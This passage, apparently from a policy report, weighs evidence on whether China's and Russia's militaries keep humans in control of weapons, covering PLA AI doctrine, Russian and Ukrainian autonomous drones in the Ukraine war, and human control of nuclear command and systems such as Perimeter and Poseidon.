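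This system covers the steps missing from the CSET requests, so it is more relevant to human control than most of the tenders. But "execute" could mean either that the software sends coordinates to gun crews who wait for a commander's order, which would make it a fast decision aid, or that the launchers fire on the software's signal unless someone intervenes. An observer who saw only the shells landing could not tell which was happening.

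*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), which assesses whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on accounts by naval, air force and army personnel from the United States, India, Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere who had encountered it. People who have sailed near a Chinese destroyer can judge how well its crew handles the ship, but they can't see whether its weapons need an officer's consent.

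The Pentagon reports to Congress every year on China's military. Its officials can use secret intelligence, so their judgement deserves more weight than a journalist's reading of a tender. But readers can't inspect that intelligence, and the Pentagon asks Congress for money to meet the threat it describes. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the December 2025 edition said that Chinese language models had "narrowed the performance gap" with American ones during 2024, which is a finding about capability rather than human control. Probasco and colleagues cite the previous year's edition for the PLA's "core operational concept", in which AI helps to identify and strike the weak points of an enemy's forces. AI could help in this way under almost any division of control between people and machines. A statement that a particular PLA unit had rehearsed attacks without an officer's approval would be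 much stronger evidence, even if the Pentagon kept its sources secret.

### Confirmed use

The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has no combat record with modern drones, but other countries have used Chinese ones. China exports armed drones to about 18 countries, according to Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025). The Iraqi army used the Chinese CH-4 in at least 260 strikes on the Islamic State group, according to a Chinese media count that Agence France-Presse repeated in 2018. In 2026, after Iran said it had shot down an American Reaper near Shiraz, independent analysts identified the wreckage as a Chinese-made Wing Loong II. EurAsian Times' *Iran Downs Chinese Wing Loong II Over Shiraz* (2026) pointed to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates as the likely operator.

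This is the strongest evidence that anyone has used a Chinese armed drone, but it is barely relevant to the claim about human control. Kania describes advanced Chinese drones as aircraft that engineers could modify to operate with more autonomy "instead of under remote control". If an operator in Iraq approved a strike, he followed Iraqi rules. The Chinese drones that analysts can confirm were used in wars are mostly remote-controlled aircraft operated by foreign forces, while the swarm that kills on a single order exists in a simulation.

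In 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, though several came close. She also found "no clear evidence" that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove people from decisions. Her paper dates from April 2020, before the swarms and the language models, so the PLA may have fielded one since. The later evidence shows much greater capability, but none of it documents a PLA attack that no human approved.

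### Why the PLA may hold back

Chinese specialists have practical reasons to distrust the weapons that American officials fear. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Their worries fall under four main headings:

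- *Data.* The PLA has little combat data with which to train weapons. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some of its records on paper.
- *Trust.* Engineers often can't explain why a neural network gives a particular answer. Authors feared that such systems would hit civilians or friendly troops, or start or escalate a war.
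- *Testing.* Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the PLA lacked agreed standards for testing.
- *Communications.* Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and long-range links to underwater vehicles are difficult or impossible to maintain.

Each of the first three is a reason to keep a person approving attacks. An admiral with no moral objection to autonomous weapons could still refuse one that might sink his own frigate. Communications problems are a reason to remove the approval step, because a drone that has lost contact can't wait for permission. Some authors wanted to solve this with better networks, but others wanted to give the machines more autonomy.

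Bresnick's selection of articles probably somewhat overstates how anxious Chinese specialists are. He searched for articles that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and people who write about strategic stability tend to think about accidents. But authors in China risk their careers by criticizing the PLA openly, so their published worries are probably milder than their private ones. The study is good evidence that the concerns exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

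The obstacles may be temporary, so China could still abandon human control. The authors suggest ways round them, including simulated data, algorithms that learn from small samples and partnerships with commercial firms. They were also writing before the PLA began asking for DeepSeek's models. An officer who kept people in the loop only because the software was bad would lose that reason as weapons became more reliable. The Party's fear of losing control over its forces is likely to last longer, since better software does not remove it.

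Commanders could also set these worries aside without solving them. Kania thought the PLA was likely to keep people in or on the loop in the near term, but that expediency might outweigh safety if a human in the loop became a liability in battle. She added that officers without recent combat experience may expect too much of new technology. They might trust a weapon that more experienced officers would reject. Kania cautioned, however, that it is hard to predict whether "the PLA or any military" would keep its position as conditions changed.

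### Rules on reviewing weapons and authorizing attacks

A written rule would be better evidence of what the PLA permits than any of this hardware. In 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, and the PLA had published no policy on how it tested such weapons. The PLA may have issued rules since then, or it may have rules it hasn't published.

China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons under Article 36, but the article does not require an officer to approve each attack.

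The PLA also has fewer people whose job is to raise legal objections. In 2020 Kania found no direct equivalent of the US military's corps of uniformed lawyers, though some Chinese officers wanted to bring legal experts into the chain of command. The Academy of Military Science held a conference on the legal problems of military AI in September 2019. The conference suggests that at least some people in the PLA care about legal limits, though it doesn't show whether the PLA will adopt them.

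Without a published rule, outsiders have to rely on general promises. The *PLA Daily* articles that Lim counted say commanders make the final decision, but a newspaper article doesn't tell the officer in charge of a swarm what to do when the link fails. The most useful document the PLA could release would be an instruction stating whether drones that lose their link must break off, may finish attacking the targets on their list or may look for new ones.

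## Check what Russia has used in Ukraine

Russia's army, unlike the PLA, is fighting a major war, and many of its drones come down where Ukrainian engineers can take them apart. Outsiders can therefore study how Russia uses these weapons at scale as well as what it advertises. Most Russian drones that use AI still attack targets a person has chosen, but since 2025 investigators have recovered a few models that appear to choose some targets themselves. Nearly all the technical evidence comes from Ukrainians, who have the best access to the wreckage and an interest in alarming their allies about what they find.

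### Reading the wreckage

An autonomous weapon might contain a camera, a fast processor and a memory card full of pictures, but each also has more ordinary uses. Ukrainian reports often mention the Jetson, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that Western drone makers such as Helsing and Skydio also use the Jetson.

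Drones often use stored pictures only to navigate, which doesn't require a weapon to choose what it attacks. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, notes in a November 2026 study with the technology site AIN that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing the ground below with stored images in the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 missile does the same with a 25-megahertz processor in a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do this.

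The table shows what an engineer might expect to find in three kinds of drone.

| Found in the wreck | Flies to preset coordinates | Terminal guidance | Selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Fast processor | Seldom | Sometimes | Usually |
| Stored pictures of terrain | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Radio, modem or cable to an operator | Optional | Usually | Optional |
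| Software trained on types of target | No | Optional | Yes |

The last two rows are the most useful. If a drone has no antenna, no modem and no spool of fibre-optic cable, nobody could have approved or called off its attack after launch. That doesn't show that the drone chose its target, because a drone programmed with the coordinates of a power station needs no link either. Software trained to recognize lorries or fuel tanks is better evidence, though it may only advise an operator. An engineer who finds such software in a drone with no link has good reason to suspect that the drone selects its own targets. The engineer would also need the mission file to determine whether the drone could search one car park or a whole province.

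### The Lancet's operator

ZALA Aero, a company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes the Lancet, Russia's main loitering munition. ZALA says it has improved the Lancet's target recognition, but it does not say how much the drone decides for itself. According to reports on the upgrades, the Lancet aims at weak points on particular vehicles and hits fast Ukrainian sea drones.

In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared such claims with combat evidence. Ukrainian specialists who had analysed footage of a strike on a sea drone told its researchers that the manoeuvres looked like a person steering, so CSIS doubted that software had flown the final approach. The specialists' view deserves some weight because Ukrainians have little reason to play down an enemy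 weapon.

A Lancet operator described a more modest capability in an interview. In the last phase of an attack, he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software ZALA sells for civilian drones that inspect energy facilities and look for fires. In the attacks CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station. The crew there selects a target, and the station sends the target's position and picture to the Lancet.

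This is automatic target recognition that helps people choose a target, followed by terminal guidance. The evidence that a person picks the target is fairly good, but how much of the final dive the software flies is less clear, because ZALA has a product to sell and the best account of "Ira" comes from one operator.

### The V2U loses its modem

The V2U is a small propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details of captured examples on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the directorate's unhedged claim that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

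Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) is more careful, adding the condition "if these reports are true". The drone carried a modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, so a pilot could watch its camera feed and fly it by hand. Calibre Defence wrote that it was unclear what Russia had trained the software to attack. That same month, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

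According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had a modem, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link. They reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely used image-recognition network. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

"Likely" is about right, because a V2U with no link leaves the human out of the loop and its software can apparently pick out vehicles and people. Russia could still have sent some of these drones to a known position and used the software only to hit whatever stood there. Gerald Mako wrote in his Lieber Institute article of April 2026 that a human commander still made the final decision to attack. That fits the Lancet, but it is hard to apply to a drone with no link unless the commander chose the target before launch.

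The V2U's best-known attack is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than it seems. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert known as "Flash", reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk and dived at vehicles and people near a market. He said the drones had noticed the crowd and decided to attack it. CSIS repeats his account as a sign that the drones select targets on their own and even make decisions as a group. But the V2U still had its modem that month, so a pilot could have seen the market and ordered the attack.

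Long War Journal suggests two other explanations. The software may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, or Russia may have trained it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. The three explanations differ in who made the decision and when, but footage of the dive would look much the same under all of them. Beskrestnov also thought the drones recognized one another by the colours painted on their wings. CSIS says its own, similar interpretation is an inference.

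Beskrestnov is also the source of the estimate that Russia was flying 30 to 50 V2Us a day by mid-May 2025. In September 2026, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, he said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI-guided drones, according to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. He named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya drone, and said that Russian software could recognize a soldier by his weapon. RT had a motive to publicize a Ukrainian official's admission that Russia was ahead. Beskrestnov's claims deserve attention because he has access to wreckage, but articles that repeat them aren't independent evidence.

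### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is cheaper and much more common than the V2U. Volunteers first built it from foam and plywood, reportedly for about $300 each. CSIS reports some 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet. In the ordinary model, an operator locks on to a target and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. If jamming cuts the link, the drone completes the attack. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, so it provides terminal guidance without target recognition.

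On 6 July 2026 a different kind of Molniya killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer's (2026) *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* gives the fullest account, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. They told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

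The drones recovered in the city had no antennas, and the computer in the one that killed the three people was not encrypted. Officials said they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and read code showing which types of target it was trained to recognize, including propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The code and the missing antennas are better proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the drone's Nvidia computer, which can also run terminal guidance, though Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the computer was "the best proof."

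Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other Russian drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The account of that drone's code comes from Ukrainian officials. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) report the same New York Times investigation, so neither is independent confirmation.

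"Fully autonomous" also leaves out that a person chose the petrol station where the drone selected what to hit. The Molniya's operators therefore had more control over the place of attack than a Harpy crew may have, but nobody could stop the drone when it went off course or when people came into its path. The finding that the drone independently selected an object within the chosen site is probably right, but the size of the area in which it would accept a propane tank as a target is unknown.

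The strike is also the best-documented case of actual Russian use, which none of the American statements asserted. The drone differs from the ordinary Molniya, whose operator has to lock on to a target. The strike may not break a Russian commitment, because Russia's UN papers let each state choose its own form of control. Ukraine said Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, which suggests an experimental programme more than a general change in how Russia's army attacks.

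Russian officials have spoken about the technology without making clear what it does. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, reported in June 2026 that defence minister Andrei Belousov had described AI functions that help drones lock on to targets, which could mean no more than terminal guidance. In August his deputy, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said the army was paying special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves. Sputnik, a state news agency, reported this under a headline about drones that strike targets on their own. Its article mentions the modules just after interceptor drones, so he may have meant drones that shoot down other drones, which would be closer to the Phalanx than to the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

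### What the cameras on Shahed drones do

Iran designed the Shahed-136, a long-range drone that explodes when it hits its target, and Russia builds it as the Geran-2. *From Shahed to Geran* (CSIS, 2026) describes how Russia received its first shipment in August 2022 and has since changed the drone's navigation, communications and warheads every few weeks. A description of a 2025 model may therefore not fit a 2026 one.

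Ukrainians have interpreted the same hardware in two ways. Analysts cited by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, said the machine vision on a Shahed with a camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer was for "terminal targeting", like the seeker head of a missile. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov described much more autonomy. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that a Shahed he called the MS001 "identifies targets, selects the highest-value one" and adjusts its course, all without outside commands.

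Klochkov claimed that the drone could select targets independently, and in a difficult way, by ranking them by value. The computer might be powerful enough, but that doesn't show that Russia has written such software or switched it on. Tom's Hardware itself calls the field tests alleged. Without target code like that reported from Zaporizhzhia, the evidence for this Shahed probably supports a finding of terminal guidance, and independent target selection remains one general's claim.

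Later reports are mostly about navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drones that compare the ground with stored pictures to depend less on satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam. Molfar identifies a vision module called Susanin on the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 and on the Molniya. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reported in December that Russia was also studying how to steer by the Earth's magnetic field. A Ukrainian presidential adviser had warned that camera-guided mass attacks at night might force Ukraine to turn off road and highway lights.

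Software that helps a drone follow a lit road to a power station makes the drone more dangerous because it is less likely to get lost, but a planner in Russia still chose the power station. DSnews reported in October 2026 that Ukraine's air force said Russia was using AI to plan routes and recognize targets. That description is too general to show whether a Geran drone's software chooses the target.

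### Jamming and the cable

Jamming is probably the main reason Russia wants drones that need no operator. It cuts the video feed that a pilot steers by and can also block satellite navigation. Terminal guidance helps only if the operator has found a target before the link fails. Preset coordinates work for fixed targets such as bridges, but they are little use against a lorry that can move.

A fibre-optic cable keeps the operator in control despite jamming, which can't reach the signal inside it. The drone unwinds the cable behind it as it flies. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at any time. CSIS lists extra weight, a smaller payload and less time in the air as drawbacks, and Calibre Defence notes that each drone needs its own operator.

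These drawbacks grow with distance, so the pressure for autonomy should be strongest behind the front. The V2U has an estimated range of 40 to 100 kilometres, depending on the version and the source. To hit a moving target that far away under human control, Russia would need a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relay stations. Molfar argues that this is why Russia is moving towards drones that search an area on their own. Drones that fly themselves also expose fewer pilots, who Kramer reports are prime targets.

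Jamming therefore does not force an army to give up human control everywhere. At short range, Russia can keep a human operator if it accepts a heavier drone. At longer range, it can limit its strikes to fixed targets chosen in advance, but a commander who is losing ground may find it hard to give up attacking moving targets.

Errors are a reason to keep people involved. Calibre Defence points out that tanks and howitzers look distinctive, but that both armies also use civilian cars near the front. Software can't easily tell a soldier's car from a farmer's unless it detects uniformed men getting in. Molfar argues that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter militarily, because the drones are cheap and numerous. That may be true if the only measure is the number of military targets destroyed, but the argument leaves out what the misdirected drones hit.

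A mistake is also likely to do Russia less harm in some places than in others. A drone that attacks the wrong object in Zaporizhzhia, a city that Ukraine holds, is very unlikely to kill Russian soldiers, but near the front it might. An army that cares little about enemy civilians but a good deal about its own soldiers could test autonomous drones on cities for a long time before trusting them near its own troops.

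### Attacks on civilians under full control

Russia's fibre-optic drones meet one of the conditions for human control that its diplomats proposed at the UN, since a person can intervene until the last moment. Mako reports that Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians, in attacks known as a "human safari". In these attacks, the operator can see the person on the screen and could turn the drone away.

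Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, according to Mako. That is more than ten casualties a day, and 120 per cent more than in 2024. Not all of these people were deliberate targets, and the count does not separate drones controlled by cable from those controlled by radio. But Mako writes that UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations describe widespread and systematic patterns, including deliberate attacks, that may amount to crimes against humanity.

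Whether a person decided on an attack is therefore a separate question from whether the attack was lawful. The pilot who chases a cyclist down a village street is committing a crime under full human control. A Phalanx gun may leave nobody time to decide and still be lawful.

Both questions arise in Zaporizhzhia. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at petrol station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. People chose the petrol stations as targets. If the drone had hit the tanks with perfect accuracy, it might have killed more people.

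Lieutenant General Moore's remark that some countries lack a moral compass could thus be true of Russian commanders whether or not they let machines decide. There is an indirect connection, because a commander who doesn't fear killing civilians has one less reason to keep an approval step. CSIS writes that Russia has kept developing the V2U's use despite civilian casualties. That is some evidence that Russia tolerates errors, but a government can be equally tolerant of errors by its pilots.

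### Ukraine under the same jamming

Ukraine's army faces the same jamming and has also experimented with drones that pick their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarizes a New Scientist report on a test near Bakhmut about two years before the V2U's first known combat use in February 2025. Ten quadcopters reportedly flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers.

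The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company, Aero Center, makes drones. He said the drones flew three to five kilometres and then switched to autonomous operation, with no video or connection. SOFX quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". Nobody filmed the attacks. Human-piloted drones later found the dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and the testers concluded from this that the autonomous drones were responsible.

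This account has weaknesses that readers would notice at once if it came from Russia. It relies on a manufacturer's description of what his own product can do, and the deaths are inferred. If the account is accurate, though, Ukraine gave these drones a looser instruction than the Molniya's, which was to attack a particular petrol station. The test may still have been lawful if the area held only soldiers, but the drones would not have recognised a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

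Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal, and Kokhanovskyy wants them changed. Kokhanovskyy called the mission a test that Ukraine never repeated on a larger scale. InternetUA, summarizing an Ars Technica article, cites a Ukrainian commander who said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions, though he could speak only for his own unit and not for every test range.

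The rule may also be less clear than it sounds. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon and its military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. It described Ukraine's use of AI as partial, with AI helping in functions such as target recognition and the last stretch of flight. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, has since said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from them.

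Ukraine has gone further in air defence. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reported interceptions in October 2026. A turret that shoots at jet-powered drones raises fewer legal problems than a drone that looks for people, whichever side owns it. The comparison with Russia should therefore leave out the turrets and cover only attack drones.

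The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use terminal guidance widely, and both have tested independent target selection. This suggests that Russia's interest in autonomy owes much to jamming and the danger to pilots, and less to Russian attitudes to human life. Ukraine's tests don't fit very well with the claim by Molfar's researchers that Russia is heading for full autonomy while "the civilized world" keeps a human in the loop.

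The remaining differences could reflect policy, but there are other possible explanations. Russia appears to have moved from tests to regular use with the V2U, while Beskrestnov says Ukraine does not yet use such AI at scale. He presented this as Ukraine falling behind, so a lack of suitable drones may explain it just as well as the rule does. Ukraine also has more to lose from a drone that errs among its own citizens on its own territory, and it depends on foreign governments that might object. The evidence is also lopsided, because Ukrainian engineers publish what they find in Russian drones and have no reason to publish the same details about their own.

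Russia's choice of targets is easier to attribute to policy. Jamming can explain why a Molniya drone has no antenna, but it doesn't explain why its operators programmed it to fly to a petrol station, or why pilots with a clear video feed chase civilians.

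## Check nuclear command separately

Nothing investigators have found in a Russian drone shows how Russia would launch a nuclear missile. Governments have also made more explicit promises about human control of nuclear weapons than of any other weapon.

### Why nuclear release is different

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people and provoke retaliation that kills millions more. By contrast, a drone that mistakes a farmer's car for a soldier's kills the people in it, and engineers can correct the software before the next flight.

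AI would also be unusually hard to test in this role. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that there is little data for training or checking such systems. A system that does well in simulations may struggle in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis.

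A human can matter before the launch decision, by judging whether a warning is true. On 26 September 1983, in the most famous false alarm, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would not begin with so few, and correctly reported a malfunction. He had no power to launch anything, but a leader who never hears a judgement like his may keep the final decision and still get it wrong.

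A state gives up less by keeping a human in charge of nuclear release than by keeping one in charge of drones, because it does not have to approve thousands of nuclear strikes a day. The main pressure to remove the human is the fear that an enemy will kill the leaders before they can give an order.

### One sentence from Lima

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024) summary. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before. The Chinese government made the same point in its own summary, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

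The statement does not define control or provide a way to verify it. Sullivan called it a basic principle to build on. In the White House transcript, he also says he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, so neither leader was giving up something he was about to do.

The wording is also narrower than it appears. Two months earlier, China did not sign a text from a Seoul summit on military AI that called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, Fortune (2024) reported. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had since changed its position, he replied only that there had been no such agreement at the previous year's summit and now there was.

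One possible explanation is that the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. A Chinese general could let software judge whether American missiles were coming and still truthfully say that Xi had decided how to respond. That arrangement would be harder to defend under the Seoul text. But China may have had other objections to the Seoul document, which covered much more than nuclear weapons.

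### What became of it in 2026

Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump's administration would carry the agreement forward. In mid-September 2026, *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) described the two countries as still divided over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that at a summit in Washington later that month, Xi called for ensuring that "the development of AI is always under human control". He was talking about AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the practical results were a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. These may do more for nuclear safety than repeating the Lima sentence would, because a leader who doubts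 a computer's warning could use a crisis line to ask the other side about it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Lawder and Chiacu reported. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear launch is surely a major military action, so the understanding covers more actions than the Lima sentence. It may require less human control, however, because Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", which would include an officer who turns a key on a computer's instruction and has little control over the decision.

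Bessent's account also gives only the American side. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". That plan would be an obvious place for a written nuclear commitment.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that contains nothing about AI or human control. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traced that line to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The declaration also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'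 from unprecedented summit*, noted that the leaders set no date for it and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the summit's decisions.

The three leaders thus did not take an easy opportunity to extend the Lima promise to Russia. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the United States or China has withdrawn it.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on AI in nuclear command. Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained.

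The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not initiate decisions about nuclear use on their own. It also takes note of the Lima statement, a promise by the United States and China, but the United States opposed the text and China declined to support it.

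RSIS reports that Russia argued it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. It says the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar.

Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, said at the end of June 2026 that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI strictly out of nuclear command (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). That is hard to reconcile with the explanations of the vote. The nuclear powers appear to agree only that a person should make the final decision and that software may help with much of what comes before it.

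None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution, so the vote does not set China or Russia apart. Britain and France voted no even though the text cites their long-standing policy of human control. It cites such declarations from each of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty except Russia.

| Text | What humans should control or take part in | China | Russia | United States |
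|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, September 2024 | All actions concerning nuclear use | Did not sign | Not invited | Endorsed |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Not a party | Affirmed |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Major military actions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not a party | Agreed, according to Bessent |

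### Perimeter, the "dead hand"

Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system that people often describe as a machine for starting a nuclear war without humans. The Soviet Union built it so that the country could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket in flight sent a signal that launched an intercontinental missile. The system entered service in early 1985.

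The best-known descriptions come from two American journalists, David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009) and Nicholas Thompson in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Both relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system. Their accounts agree on the main steps:

1. In a crisis, someone at the top switches the system on. Until then it lies largely dormant.
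2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. The system checks whether the General Staff can still communicate. If it can, the people there keep the decision.
4. If there have been explosions and the General Staff is silent, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers launch the command rockets, these fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

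In this account, a human acts at the beginning and again near the end. With the first decision, the leader exercises control in advance by setting the conditions under which others may launch later. The leader also gains a reason to wait. Yarynich argued that a leader who received an unclear warning could switch on Perimeter instead of firing at once, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

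Accounts conflict about whether a human crew had to act before the missiles launched. In *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study based on interviews with former Soviet officials, General Varfolomei Korobushin described a system that would launch the missiles automatically if the command centres were gone and sensors detected light, radiation and pressure. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told the same researchers that engineers had designed an automatic version but the military leadership rejected it. Hoffman also concluded that the Soviet Union considered full automation but chose to keep a crew, which is consistent with Surikov's account. Korobushin may have been describing the rejected design or leaving out the crew. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the crew existed.

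The accounts are also vague about who may switch the system on. They differ over whether software checks the conditions or the officers work through them as a list, which affects how much the crew could contribute. Officers cut off in a bunker would have few ways to find out whether an earthquake and a broken cable had caused a false alarm. They could refuse to launch, but they would have been trained to go ahead.

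Much less is known about the system today. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter was on duty and could pass orders to launchers that other links could not reach. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Neither statement settled whether officers still take the last step. The presence of command rockets alone does not prove that a system is automated, since the United States also kept rockets for broadcasting launch orders until 1991.

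China has no well-documented equivalent. The Pentagon's annual reports instead describe China moving towards "early warning counterstrike", which means launching after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's missiles land. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and passing on the warning take up part of that time. Under this posture, Xi could keep sole authority to launch and still have only minutes to judge his computers' output.

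### Poseidon

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Putin presented it in 2018, and in October 2025 he announced a test in which a submarine had released it and its reactor had started. Common estimates put its range at around 10,000 kilometres, but estimates of its speed vary widely. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take just over four days to travel 10,000 kilometres.

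Radio signals penetrate only a short distance into seawater, so a torpedo running deep would be hard to contact. No reliable public source explains whether Russia could call it off. Nobody can recall an ordinary nuclear missile after launch, but it lands within an hour. Two governments could agree to a ceasefire while a Poseidon torpedo still had three days to travel.

Russia's Poseidon torpedo steers itself, but if officers programme it to attack a particular port, they have chosen the target, and it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The concern is that by the time the torpedo arrives, nobody may want the attack any more. A reliable way to disarm it during the journey would largely remove that problem.

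### Shared interest or cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and faces no penalty for breaking it. The Lima sentence comes close to this. Cheap talk can still be believable when the speaker has no reason to lie, and Xi has little reason to want software that could start a nuclear war without him. Such software would take away his most important power and might get his country destroyed by mistake. An American president is in the same position. Outsiders should therefore trust the promise mainly because of these interests, with the sentence itself adding only a little assurance.

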